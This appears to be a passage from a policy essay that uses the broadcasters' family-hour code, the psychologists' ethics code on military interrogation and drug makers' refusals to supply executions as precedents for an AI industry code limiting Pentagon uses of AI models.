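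Industries took over the censor's role where distributors could keep unapproved work from customers and the code's rules were vague. The film studios owned cinemas, and comics wholesalers were nervous about unapproved titles, so a refusal from the code office was close to a ban. Wording such as "fairly" and "disrespect for established authority" let one official decide what the ban covered. Breen could therefore consider whether a film would offend the German government, and Murphy could object to a black astronaut, without anyone amending the rules. Console makers and big shops also controlled access to game buyers, but the games board had much less to decide because it only chose a label.

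To make competitors obey, a code has to block those who break it from reaching customers. Film studios ignored their own rules until they tied them to access to cinemas, and Marvel no longer had to follow the Comics Code once newsstands would sell an issue without the seal. AI developers can sell to the Pentagon directly, so an AI code would have no equivalent of the cinemas. Its members would have to enforce it by penalizing each other or through the cloud companies that host the models, several of which have signed the Pentagon's terms themselves.

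## The television code and informal government pressure

American television stations, unlike film studios and comics publishers, needed a federal licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided whether to renew it but could not legally censor programmes. In 1974 and 1975 its chairman, Richard Wiley, got around that ban by pressing broadcasters to put the rule he wanted into their own code. A lawsuit later brought the networks' memos into court, so his use of the code is unusually well documented.

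### How the family hour got into the code

In June 1974 a House committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on its efforts to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. The staff of FCC chairman Richard Wiley suggested formal steps such as new rules. The appeals judge Sneed (1979) wrote in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc.* that Wiley thought many of these steps would raise serious free speech problems and decided to try to persuade the networks informally.

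On 22 November Wiley told the heads of ABC, CBS and NBC that "something had to be done". Ferguson, the trial judge in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976), quotes an NBC executive's note of "some not very veiled threats" at the meeting. Wiley had said that the commission might add questions about sex and violence to the licence renewal forms, or issue a policy statement on what it expected of stations. Ferguson found that Wiley believed such action would be unconstitutional.

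Arthur Taylor, the president of CBS, agreed that there was a problem but wanted a rule for the whole industry. When CBS had earlier replaced children's programmes that people complained about, independent stations picked up the old ones and took its young viewers. CBS lost money, and children kept watching the same material. The code of the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's trade association, offered a way to bind CBS's competitors too.

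The code also hid the government's pressure. On 18 December the New York Times reported that Wiley might use the prospect of public hearings as leverage. Taylor called Wiley and told him to keep quiet, because open pressure would make it impossible to achieve anything through the code. CBS had been drafting a letter to Wiley, but the draft dated that same day was addressed instead to the chairman of the code's review board, which made the proposal look like self-regulation.

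ABC and NBC were willing to announce a family hour, but they did not want the code's staff to enforce one. At a committee meeting on 28 January 1975, a station manager from Duluth asked why not simply tell Wiley no. The CBS representative answered that the commission would regulate if the industry came up with nothing. A week later ABC and NBC voted for the CBS version. They still opposed enforcement by the code's staff, but the FCC's report to Congress was about two weeks away and neither wanted to be the network that had blocked the rule.

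The association adopted the policy on 8 April. It barred entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" from the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it, but did not define "inappropriate". A CBS executive later wrote that most members would have voted against the policy in a secret ballot.

### The 1976 ruling

The writers', directors' and actors' guilds sued, as did Tandem Productions, the producer of *All in the Family*, a comedy that CBS had moved to a later slot. After weeks of testimony, Ferguson ruled for them on most points. He held that officials may offer broadcasters suggestions, but may not attach even vague threats or demand a commitment to comply. The threats themselves violated the First Amendment, even though Wiley had never issued an order, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the networks would have acted differently without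 the threats.

The commission had also made policy without the public notice and comment that federal law requires. Wiley had refused to let a citizens' group observe his meetings with the networks. At trial he said he had been speaking for parents, but the judge said some of those parents had been denied a hearing.

The networks and the association argued that their policy was private. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a trade association can normally adopt whatever rules it likes. Ferguson rejected this defence because FCC pressure had been a substantial cause of the policy, which made the networks "surrogates" for the government. He also found that the commission, the networks and the association had worked together to take programming decisions away from individual stations. Before holding the private companies liable, he required proof that the pressure had helped cause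 the policy, and he found it in their memos. Under his ruling, the companies that gave in had broken the law along with the official who threatened them, and might owe Tandem damages.

An AI standards body that gave in to a threat would probably not be liable in the same way. Ferguson relied heavily on the broadcasters' duty, as licensed trustees of the public airwaves, to make their own programming decisions, and AI developers have no such duty.

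Ferguson granted a modest remedy, declaring the threats illegal and saying the association could not enforce the policy. He would not order CBS to move *All in the Family* back, because that would have put a judge in charge of the schedule. The networks could keep the family hour if they independently thought it was a good idea. By then they had publicly committed to it, and Ferguson admitted he could not undo all the effects of Wiley's campaign.

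### Why the appeals court vacated it

In 1979 the Ninth Circuit vacated the judgment without deciding whether Wiley had broken the law. Sneed held that the FCC should have considered the claims first, because they concerned how it regulates broadcasting. He also doubted that individual stations were as independent as Ferguson assumed, since courts had upheld other limits on what they could air. He wrote that informal pressure was common in government and that people tended to call it leadership when they liked the results.

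Ferguson had objected that the commission could not fairly judge misconduct by its own chairman. Sneed replied that the chairman's actions were misconduct only if Ferguson was right about the law. This answer is weak because an agency also has an interest in that legal question. In 1983 the commission concluded that Wiley had not coerced anyone.

The trial ruling is therefore not a binding precedent. The factual record is still valuable, and Sneed himself called Wiley's activities "beyond dispute".

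### The antitrust case that ended the code

By 1983 the code itself had collapsed, for a different reason. Federal antitrust lawyers had sued the association in June 1979 over rules that limited the minutes of commercials per hour, the number of interruptions, and the number of products in a short commercial. The government alleged that these rules restricted the supply of advertising and competition over its format, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982).

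Judge Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, struck down the third rule without a trial. The rule barred advertisers from promoting two products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds, so a firm that needed only 30 seconds had to buy 60. This could cost it more than $100,000 extra on a popular network programme. He left the other two sets of rules for trial because the limited hours in a day and the FCC's expectations might have restricted commercials even without the code.

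An AI standards body might try the same defences as the association. The association said the code was voluntary, but Greene pointed to its monitoring and its power to suspend stations, which then lost the right to display its seal. The association also argued that limiting commercials served the public. Greene answered that a court in an antitrust case considers only the effect on competition, and that only Congress can make exceptions. Finally, the association said that government bodies had endorsed the code, and the FCC had praised the limits on advertising minutes. Greene held that such praise gave no immunity, though he left open whether it might carry some weight at trial.

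The association agreed to abandon all three sets of rules without a trial, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (1982) took effect on 23 November. The association also dropped the provisions that the lawsuit had not challenged, including its bans on advertising liquor and firearms. The Christian Science Monitor's *'We'll be right back, after these many words'* reported that the networks promised to keep their own standards, while a few local stations were already advertising vodka. The FCC, under a new chairman, declined to replace the dropped standards.

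Wiley's successors had no use for the code, so the government, which had once relied on it, let it end. An AI standards body could likewise adopt a rule because one department wanted it and then be sued by another.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

The main precedent for Ferguson was *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had sent notices to a book distributor listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The notices said the commission could recommend prosecution, and the police received copies. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but the distributor stopped selling the titles. Four publishers sued and won. The Court took into account that the commission had set out to suppress the books and had succeeded.

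*Bantam Books* also explains why the publishers could sue even though the threats had gone to a distributor. A distributor with many titles loses little by dropping one, so it has little reason to go to court. The publisher of that title has much more at stake.

The Court restated the test in *NRA v. Vullo* in May 2024. A plaintiff must show that a person could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that, if this was true, the association had a valid First Amendment claim.

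Judges look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. No single factor decides the case. An offer of leniency can count as a threat, since it implies that the official will be less lenient with those who refuse. Officials may still criticise and argue, even forcefully.

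Wiley would probably fail this test. He led the agency that renewed the stations' licences, and he raised the renewal forms in a private meeting. NBC's executive wrote down that he had heard a threat. Wiley's public speeches alone would be a closer case.

A month after *Vullo*, the Court made such cases harder to bring. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of something a particular official did. General evidence of government pressure was not enough to link particular officials to decisions about the plaintiffs' own posts, because the platforms had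 their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the officials' contacts with them.

Under *Murthy*, an outsider must prove why the company acted in order to have standing to sue. This largely removes the advantage that Ferguson gave plaintiffs when he said that a threat was illegal whatever the broadcasters' motives. Tandem might have met that requirement, because Ferguson found that CBS moved *All in the Family* to comply with what it expected the code's staff to decide, but few plaintiffs will have a finding that specific.

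### A threat to an AI standards body

Suppose a standards body's members agree not to supply models for mass surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data. A defence official calls the body's director and says members may have trouble getting their next models cleared for release unless the body drops the rule. Two weeks later, the board deletes it.

The call looks like a threat under *Vullo*. The Pentagon may not control releases itself, but the Rhode Island commission had no power to prosecute either. The official would have been using persuasion if he or she had said only that the rule was dangerous and the board should reconsider. The official could probably also have lawfully said that the Pentagon would buy from non-members, since the government can choose its suppliers.

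The body would find it harder to show that the official was trying to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, officials allegedly wanted to silence someone. Here the official wants a service, and might not mind what opinions the body publishes as long as its members supply the models. As in Anthropic's case, free speech law would protect the body's public arguments for the rule better than the rule itself. The body might also argue, without relying on free speech law, that the official had no legal authority to use release decisions this way.

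The standards body would have the clearest standing to sue because the official threatened it directly. But it has just given in, and its members want government contracts and approvals. Like the Rhode Island distributor, it may prefer not to sue.

A member that voted to keep the rule would have more reason to sue. If the official had threatened that member too, it could challenge the threat directly. Otherwise it would have to explain how it was harmed, since it could still put the restriction in its own contracts. It would have lost its competitors' promise to do the same, but the government would say that those competitors made their own choice.

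People who fear surveillance would have the weakest case. The writers in 1975 could point to programmes that a network had moved, but a citizen would have to show that the deletion would lead the government to use a member's model on them specifically. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a similar chain of predictions about surveillance as too speculative.

Even a successful plaintiff might get little. A judge could order officials to stop making threats, but would be unlikely to order the body to restore the rule, much as Ferguson left the television schedule in place. Damages are also unlikely. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation. A statute does allow such claims against state officials such as Vullo, but in July 2025 an appeals court held that she was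 immune.

The most useful evidence would be a change in the members' votes. In 1975 ABC and NBC opposed code enforcement on 28 January and voted for it on 4 February, and Ferguson found no credible explanation except the approaching report to Congress. A plaintiff in the AI case would want a recorded vote to keep the restriction, a note of the official's call, and a later vote to drop it without a new technical or commercial reason. Without the first vote, the government could argue that the members deleted the rule to match the "any lawful use" contracts that several developers have already signed, and under *Murthy* that argument might be enough to end the case.

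Much of this evidence would be in private hands. Ferguson had hundreds of exhibits and thousands of pages of sworn testimony, which plaintiffs can usually demand only after a judge lets their case proceed. Some conversations with the Pentagon would also be classified, and the government could ask a court to keep them secret. The body could create its own record by logging every official request and requiring members to give written reasons for their votes. But members might not want such a log. Taylor asked Wiley to stay in the background because the other broadcasters would find it easier to give way if nobody could see the government pressuring them.

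## The psychologists' ethics code and military interrogation

The American Psychological Association's ethics code is the closest precedent for the pressure an AI code would face. The Pentagon wanted the code to restrict psychologists less, and the association's own officials helped. The Pentagon did not need to threaten the association, because the association wanted the jobs, grants and goodwill it could offer.

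After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques" on prisoners, including waterboarding. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, authorised a similar set without waterboarding. Psychologists advised interrogators at both the CIA and the Department of Defense. The American Psychological Association, which has more than 120,000 members, had to decide whether its code allowed this work.

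### A rule that let members follow the law

The association adopted a revised code in August 2002. Its standard 1.02 covered conflicts between a psychologist's ethical duties and "law, regulations, or other governing legal authority", which the association understood to include a military superior's orders. The psychologist first had to declare a commitment to the code and try to resolve the conflict. If that failed, the psychologist "may adhere to the requirements of the law". This quotation comes from Georgia's licensing rules, which copied the standard's wording and are published by Justia. The previous version of the standard mentioned only "law" and did not give this permission.

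The evidence is against critics' suspicion that the association wrote this change for interrogators. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), which the association commissioned from a law firm, found that the drafters proposed it in October 2000, eleven months before the September 11 attacks. Therapists wanted to be able to obey subpoenas for patients' records, often in child custody cases. Military and prison psychologists wanted to be able to obey similar orders because refusing could lead to a court martial or cost them their jobs. Critics also called the change a "Nuremberg defence", after the Nazi defendants who said they had followed orders. The drafters discussed that defence when they revised a neighbouring rule on employers' demands, but apparently nobody raised it about standard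 1.02.

Standard 1.02 resembles an "any lawful use" clause because both let the law override a private restriction. But the standard only permitted psychologists to put the law first, so they could still refuse, whereas a supplier that signs an "any lawful use" clause gives up the right to refuse. In a shared code for AI developers, a rule like 1.02 would leave each member free to keep its use restrictions. But it would also stop the other members from disciplining one that dropped its restrictions under a government order, when discipline would be most needed.

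Both kinds of clause also depend on who interprets the law. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that physical pain was torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury "such as organ failure". Psychological harm had to last "for months or even years". The next year, Pentagon lawyers concluded that the US law against torture did not apply to the interrogation of detainees. A psychologist who deferred to the law was therefore deferring to the executive branch's judgment of its own conduct. OpenAI's weapons clause, which applies only where law or policy already requires human control, has the same weakness.

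### How the association chose its task force

In November 2004 the New York Times reported on a leaked Red Cross document alleging that psychologists at Guantánamo Bay had been involved in coercion "tantamount to torture". The association decided to set up a task force on ethics and national security. Its staff first proposed ten members, four of them from the military or the Pentagon. The board asked for open nominations instead and received 111 names, about 70 percent of them from outside the military and government.

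The selection committee nevertheless chose six members with Pentagon ties, three without, and a nonvoting chair. Hoffman and colleagues traced this partly to Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. The day before the committee met, she gave the association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, a letter naming five of the six members with Pentagon ties. The only other outside document the committee had was a binder of the nominees. Dunivin was married to Russ Newman, who ran the association's most powerful department. Newman attended the task force as an observer and spoke in support of its military members, and the association never disclosed his conflict of interest.

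Morgan Banks, a senior psychologist at the Army's Special Operations Command, was another of the six. He had commented on the proposal for the task force before the board voted on it. Before the meeting, he suggested that interrogations should be "safe, legal, ethical and effective", a phrase from a draft military policy that he and Dunivin had written. Behnke then recommended the phrase in an email that he drafted for the chair to send as her own.

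*All the President's Psychologists* (2015), a report by critics of the association, quotes an email from a staff member thanking a former CIA psychologist for his help. The staff member wrote that "very carefully selected" members had represented the psychologist's views well. But Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that the CIA had influenced the outcome. They found much more evidence about the Pentagon's role.

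### Three days in June 2005

The task force met from 24 to 26 June. Michael Wessells, a Columbia University professor who worked on protecting children in war zones, argued that psychologists should follow the Geneva Conventions whatever the government's lawyers thought. The Pentagon's psychologists replied that they agreed with the conventions in principle but could not accept limits that differed from US law. The association's president-elect, Gerald Koocher, called international law a "distraction", and the group rejected Wessells's proposal.

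On the second day Behnke circulated a draft that barred psychologists from advising on techniques that cause psychological distress, "except for a clear, legitimate purpose" such as preventing violence. That exception would have covered most interrogations of suspected terrorists, but Banks and others still objected. Banks wrote a replacement by hand, asking psychologists only to be "mindful" that a detainee might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

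The American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) has 12 statements. The first forbids psychologists from taking part in torture or "other cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment", but does not define those words. Others let psychologists advise on interrogations, as long as they do not also treat the detainee or use medical records to harm him. The fourth tells them to obey US law and cites standard 1.02 of the ethics code, but adds that they "may refuse for ethical reasons" to follow unjust orders. The task force members recorded that they disagreed about whether international human rights standards belonged in the code. They voted seven to one, with one abstention, to keep their discussions private.

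The three members without Pentagon ties approved the report, and its defenders later cited their approval as proof of consensus. The three said they approved it because Behnke had promised a casebook showing where the limits lay. Wessells remembered a deadline of four to six months. He resigned in January 2006, after learning that nobody had started the casebook. Five years later, Behnke produced 30 pages of examples and told colleagues he would post them "quietly, very quietly".

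The association's board adopted the report as policy within a week, by email. Normally only the council of representatives, the association's elected assembly, could adopt policy, and it was due to meet about six weeks later. The board declared an emergency because of bad publicity. The Pentagon was impatient too, and a staff member wrote that Rumsfeld's assistant would be "waiting by the fax". Hoffman and colleagues found emailed votes from only 11 of the 12 directors, so the decision may not have been valid under local law. According to *APA Interrogation Policies*, the association then wrongly announced several times that the council had approved the report.

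### What the Hoffman review found

The association commissioned its inquiry in November 2014, after the reporter James Risen accused it in a book of helping the government. David Hoffman's team of six lawyers read more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. They could not compel anyone to testify and had no access to classified material.

The lawyers concluded that association officials had colluded with Pentagon officials to keep the ethics guidelines no stricter than the military's own. The association officials mainly wanted to please the Pentagon, one of the largest employers of psychologists and a source of millions of dollars in grants and contracts. They also wanted better publicity and more work for the profession. The lawyers found no evidence that these officials knew about the enhanced interrogation programme, but found that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and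 chose not to look into it.

The strongest evidence is in the emails. For years after the task force met, Behnke regularly asked Banks to approve the association's statements before issuing them, and told him that "discretion about prior review is essential". He also helped Banks write a letter lobbying the association's own president. From 2006 Behnke taught ethics on the Army's interrogation course at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, without telling the board. Most of the fees went to the association.

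The association did little to enforce its code against military psychologists. Ethics staff decided complaints using only what the parties sent in and did not interview witnesses, although their rules allowed them to request more information. One complaint remained a "preliminary investigation" for six years before the staff closed it.

The emails leave little doubt that the two sides coordinated the wording. They are weaker evidence of how the guidelines affected detainees, because Hoffman's team saw few of the military's own records. Psychologists had been helping at Guantánamo before the task force existed, and some would probably have continued without its approval.

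### The military psychologists' objections

Banks said the review read too much like a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*. Banks, Dunivin and Larry James, another Army psychologist on the task force, sued the association, Hoffman and his firm for defamation. The American Psychological Association's *Am Psych Assn en banc brief* (2024) also lists Behnke as a plaintiff.

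The military psychologists argue that by 2005 the Pentagon's rules prohibited abuse, so guidelines that matched those rules could not have been meant to permit it. Banks and Behnke also told Hoffman's team that detainees were safer with a psychologist watching, because interrogators with total control over a prisoner tend to become harsher. Hoffman and colleagues replied that the military guidance was as general as the association's and did not rule out stress positions or sleep deprivation. They accepted that a psychologist might make a good safety monitor, but doubted that anyone could do that job while helping make the interrogation effective.

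Even if the plaintiffs are right about the military's rules, the association's guidelines added almost nothing to them. If a profession copies its client's rules, it has no limits of its own when the client changes them.

The courts have not resolved this dispute. A trial judge dismissed the suit under a District of Columbia law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them. In 2023 a panel of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals held part of that law invalid. The full court disagreed in *Banks v. Hoffman* (2025) and sent the plaintiffs' remaining arguments back to the panel. It decided whether the local council had the power to pass the law, not whether the review was accurate.

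### The psychiatrists refuse

Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors, could do much of the same work. In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association said that its members should not take part directly in interrogating detainees. The American Medical Association took a similar position in June. Both still allowed doctors to give interrogators general training.

That same June, the Pentagon issued an instruction that favoured psychologists over physicians as behavioural science consultants, the people who advise interrogators. Physicians would not ordinarily fill the role, but could if no qualified psychologist was available. William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary who issued the instruction, told reporters that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the decision, and noted that the psychiatrists had not offered the same. The psychiatrists' refusal kept most of them out of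 the interrogations, which continued with psychologists instead.

The psychiatrists' refusal was only one cause. The psychologists' association had known since January 2005 that the Pentagon was writing this policy, and it wanted psychologists rather than psychiatrists to have the lead role. That competition helped loosen the psychologists' guidelines a year before the psychiatrists took their position. Psychologists also did not fully replace psychiatrists, since Behnke's course at Fort Huachuca occasionally included psychiatrists.

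Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon might have changed its policy if the psychologists' association had joined the other two in taking a stricter position. This is plausible, because the military would have had no willing profession to turn to. But it could still have hired individuals who belonged to none of the associations. Banks was not a member of the psychologists' association, so it could not have expelled him. A professional code binds nonmembers only if a licensing board or employer enforces it.

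### How members tightened the rules

In August 2005 the council asked the ethics committee to consider changing standard 1.02 so that members could use it only in ways consistent with "basic principles of human rights". Those words were already in the code's introduction, but the introduction was not binding. Behnke drafted the committee's refusal and delayed the change for another four years. He also helped write council resolutions on interrogation in 2006 and 2007, clearing the wording with Banks and softening the limits.

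Ordinary members bypassed him in 2008 with a petition that forced a vote of the whole membership. The measure, which passed, barred psychologists from working where people were held in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or an independent human rights group.

The council still had to put the members' vote into effect, and in February 2009 the military psychologists organised to limit it. The word "unlawful" was added to the title of the council's resolution. The members had voted for an international standard, but the added word let the Pentagon decide whether it applied. The Pentagon had just reported that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions, so by its own account it had no unlawful sites. James told his colleagues that the resolution would have no practical effect.

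The council finally amended standard 1.02 in February 2010, after giving the ethics committee a deadline. The new text removed the permission to follow the law and forbade anyone to use the standard "to justify or defend violating human rights". The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) gives 1 June 2010 as the date the change took effect.

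In August 2015, a month after Hoffman's team delivered its findings, the council passed a much broader ban by 157 votes to 1, according to Discover's *Psychologists Enact Interrogation Ban*. Under the text quoted in Common Dreams (2015), psychologists "shall not conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" national security interrogations. Roll Call's *APA Bans Psychologist Involvement in National Security Interrogations* (2015) noted that the ban covered even interrogations without coercion. To find a violation, it was now enough to establish that a psychologist had been present at one, whereas the 2005 guidelines had required someone to judge whether a technique was cruel or degrading.

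### Guantánamo after the ban

By the end of 2015 the military had withdrawn psychologists from much of their work with detainees at Guantánamo, citing the association's new policy. A private code had changed what the Pentagon did, probably because military psychologists did not want to risk their licences or their standing in the profession. But the Pentagon was giving up less than it would have in 2005, because President Obama had limited all agencies to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual in 2009 and no new prisoners had arrived at Guantánamo since 2008.

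The ban also had a downside for detainees. In January 2016 Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, wrote to the association about the ban's effects. The Society for Military Psychology's summary of the issue includes the complaint that the policy kept psychologists from serving detainees as well as from interrogating them. In August 2018 the association's council voted 105 to 57 against letting military psychologists treat detainees at sites covered by the ban. Opponents of the change feared that a psychologist under military command could not be a detainee's independent therapist. The vote kept the ban in place, but with far less agreement than in 2015.

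The association is rewriting the entire code, and the revision was still a draft in August 2026. The American Psychological Association's December 2024 draft, *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), tells members in its introduction to resolve conflicts with the law "in keeping with basic principles of human rights", but does not say that they may follow the law if this fails.

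Some bodies that copied the old rules kept them after the association had changed its own. The Pentagon's 2013 policy on behavioural science consultants still contained the full task force report. Georgia's licensing rules still had the 2002 version of standard 1.02 in April 2024. If governments or customers copy an AI code into contracts and regulations, a weak clause could likewise remain there after the code itself is fixed.

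### Why the code was easy to weaken and slow to repair

Critics focused mostly on Standard 1.02, but the undefined words in the 2005 guidelines probably did more damage. Everyone on the task force could oppose "torture" while the Justice Department decided what the word meant. If the guidelines had named stress positions and sleep deprivation, as Wessells wanted, the Pentagon would have had to ask for those words to be removed, and the members would have noticed. If an AI code banned "mass surveillance" without defining it, a government could likewise decide what the term meant.

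The association also gave one employee too many jobs. Behnke drafted the guidelines, handled the press, managed the council's resolutions and oversaw complaints, so the Pentagon needed only one reliable ally. The board then used its emergency power to adopt his draft as policy before the elected council could debate it. A standards body could make this harder by separating those jobs, disclosing its contacts with officials and requiring a full vote before it loosens any restriction.

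The members repaired the code because they could act without the leadership's consent. They could force a referendum, and their council could set deadlines for the ethics committee. Critics had also kept notes and documents, and the association had saved most of its emails from 2004 onwards. The repair still took ten years, and the most complete ban came only after a journalist's book embarrassed the board into paying for an independent inquiry.

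An AI standards body would also have different voters. Most psychologists never worked for the Pentagon, so they lost nothing by voting against its wishes. The members of an AI body would be a handful of companies, several of which already supply the Pentagon under "any lawful use" terms. Those companies' employees, the nearest equivalent to the psychologists who signed the petition, would have no vote unless the body's founders gave them one.

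## Drug makers' refusal to supply executions

The Pentagon could use psychologists instead, so the psychiatrists' refusal did not stop the interrogations. American states that execute prisoners by lethal injection faced a more united group of suppliers. By 2016, every company with federal approval to make the drugs publicly opposed their use in executions, and many prohibited it in their sales terms. The companies decided separately, without adopting a joint code, although European governments pushed some of them.

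### How the refusals spread

Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011) reported that 34 of the 35 states with lethal injection used the same anaesthetic, sodium thiopental, and that only one American company, Hospira, made it. Hospira had no plant in the United States that could produce the drug, so it planned to make it in Italy. The Italian authorities said they would not allow exports that might be used in executions. Hospira also opposed that use, but it could not promise to keep the drug out of prisons and feared that Italy would hold it liable if any reached them. In January 2011 it stopped making the drug, which also deprived hospitals of it.

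States switched to pentobarbital, a related sedative. Lundbeck, a Danish company, was the only licensed US maker of the injectable form, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Lundbeck wrote to 16 states asking them not to use the drug in executions, and that they ignored the request. In July 2011, Lundbeck announced controls on distribution. It made the drug in Kansas, so European export law could not stop those sales. The company restricted them voluntarily, but kept the drug on the market because patients needed it.

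European governments meanwhile tried to stop exports of execution drugs. Germany's drug industry agreed to the health minister's request not to export thiopental for executions, according to Stafford. Britain imposed an export control, then asked for a rule covering the whole European Union. In an April 2011 letter published by the UK Parliament (2011), the government explained that a seller could otherwise avoid one country's control by shipping the drugs through another member state.

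That December, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1352/2011* (2011) required an export licence for thiopental, pentobarbital and similar drugs. It did not ban exports outright because hospitals abroad use the same drugs. According to its preamble, exporters had objected to their "involuntary association" with executions, and the rule would put them all under uniform conditions. European law therefore backed companies' refusal to supply American prisons. It also meant that no European exporter could profit from another's refusal, which is what a shared code is supposed to achieve.

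Pfizer, which had bought Hospira in 2015, announced its own restrictions on 13 May 2016. With that announcement, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016). But *Pfizer's Death Penalty Ban Highlights the Black Market in Execution Drugs* (The Intercept, 2016) noted that Pfizer had never been known to supply drugs for executions, and that states were already buying them secretly elsewhere.

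### Resale bans and recalls

Drug makers mostly sell to wholesalers, which sell to hospitals and pharmacies. Prisons also have ordinary reasons to buy sedatives, since they run clinics. Refusing only direct orders from execution teams would achieve very little, so the restriction had to apply to each later buyer as well.

Lundbeck replaced its distributors with a single channel that shipped directly to health care customers. It refused orders from prisons in states carrying out executions. Corrections1 reported that Lundbeck had to approve each order and that buyers had to agree in writing not to resell the drug to prisons. The company threatened to take action against any distributor that broke the agreement. Its chief executive admitted that the company could not guarantee success, according to The Hindu.

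Pfizer (2016) sold seven restricted products only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, on condition that they did not resell the products to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they would use them only for prescribed patient care. Pfizer also said it would monitor distribution and act on violations.

By late 2017 Pfizer's list had grown to 13 products, and the company had asked all 31 states with lethal injection to return any stock for a full refund, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017). Nevada refused, according to Fox Business' *The Latest*. A state can ignore a recall request without penalty unless a court enforces it.

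The companies had commercial reasons for these efforts. In a Supreme Court brief, the Association for Accessible Medicines (2018), which represents makers of generic drugs, cited the harm to a company's reputation from an execution, especially a botched one, and the risk that shareholders would sell. It also mentioned that an executed man's family had sued a manufacturer and a wholesaler. The association took no position on the death penalty.

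These reasons applied to each company whatever its competitors did. Prisons buy a few vials at a time, while hospitals are the main market, so a company that supplied executions when others refused would have gained very little. The refusals could therefore spread without an industry code or penalties. An AI developer that drops its use restrictions when others keep theirs can win large Pentagon contracts, so AI developers are much less likely to show the same restraint without a code or penalties.

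### How states got around the refusals

States first tried buying abroad. Several bought thiopental from an overseas pharmacy operating from the back room of an unrelated business, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren. A federal court then ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to block unapproved imports of the drug. In April 2017 the agency told Texas and Arizona to export or destroy shipments it had detained (Brennan 2017, *FDA to Texas and Arizona*). By enforcing drug law against the states, the FDA helped the drug makers, although it was not acting on their behalf.

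Some states switched drugs, often to midazolam, another sedative, which doctors do not use alone to keep patients unconscious during surgery. In their brief, the generic makers describe an Arizona execution that took nearly two hours and 15 doses. The refusals may therefore have made some executions more painful. Tennessee's failed attempt to execute Christa Pike in September 2026 is weaker evidence of this. Pike survived two doses of pentobarbital, but her lawyers say the drug probably pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream (Miller and Mesa, 2026, *Map of States With Most Executions*).

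Compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order, gave states a more lasting source of execution drugs. Texas bought pentobarbital from one near Houston in 2013. After the purchase became public, the pharmacist, Jasper Lovoi, demanded the vials back and offered a refund, as The Texas Tribune (2013) reported. The state kept them, saying it had bought them legally.

Secrecy laws protected suppliers from that kind of exposure. They also stopped manufacturers from finding out whether a wholesaler had broken its agreement, as the generic makers complained in 2018. South Carolina's experience suggests that secrecy mattered a lot. The state carried out no executions for 13 years after 2011 and blamed a lack of drugs. Its legislature passed a secrecy law in May 2023, officials had pentobarbital by September, and executions resumed a year later. Supplying an execution hurt a company mainly through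 publicity, so hiding the supplier's name removed most of the pressure on it to refuse.

Other states turned to methods that did not need medicines. In 2024, Alabama became the first state to execute a prisoner with nitrogen gas, according to the Associated Press' *US carries out 25 executions this year* (2024). The Death Penalty Information Center reported that Idaho made the firing squad its primary method starting in July 2026.

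The federal government also found a supplier, and one small manufacturer was enough for it to resume executions. In a 2026 report, the Justice Department said it had secured a source of pentobarbital in the summer of 2019. It then carried out 13 executions between July 2020 and January 2021, its first in 17 years. The Intercept (2024) described the company identified as the seller, Absolute Standards, as a small family business in Connecticut. Its president told state legislators that it had stopped making the drug in December 2020 and would not resume. By that December, the government had nearly finished its executions.

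Buying execution drugs in secret can be difficult and expensive. Smith (2026) reported in *Indiana plans to proceed with execution after botched Tennessee attempt* that Indiana still had no drugs a month before its execution of Jeffrey Weisheit in November 2026. Officials later confirmed paying $275,000 for six vials of pentobarbital. Rahman (2026) reported in *Indiana executes murderer with drug linked to pharmacy facing state probe* that Weisheit's lawyers said a hospital would have paid $9,000, and that they named the seller as a pharmacy regulators were threatening to close. If the lawyers' figure is right, the state paid about 30 times the normal price, but it still carried out the execution.

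### The lawsuits in Arkansas and Nevada

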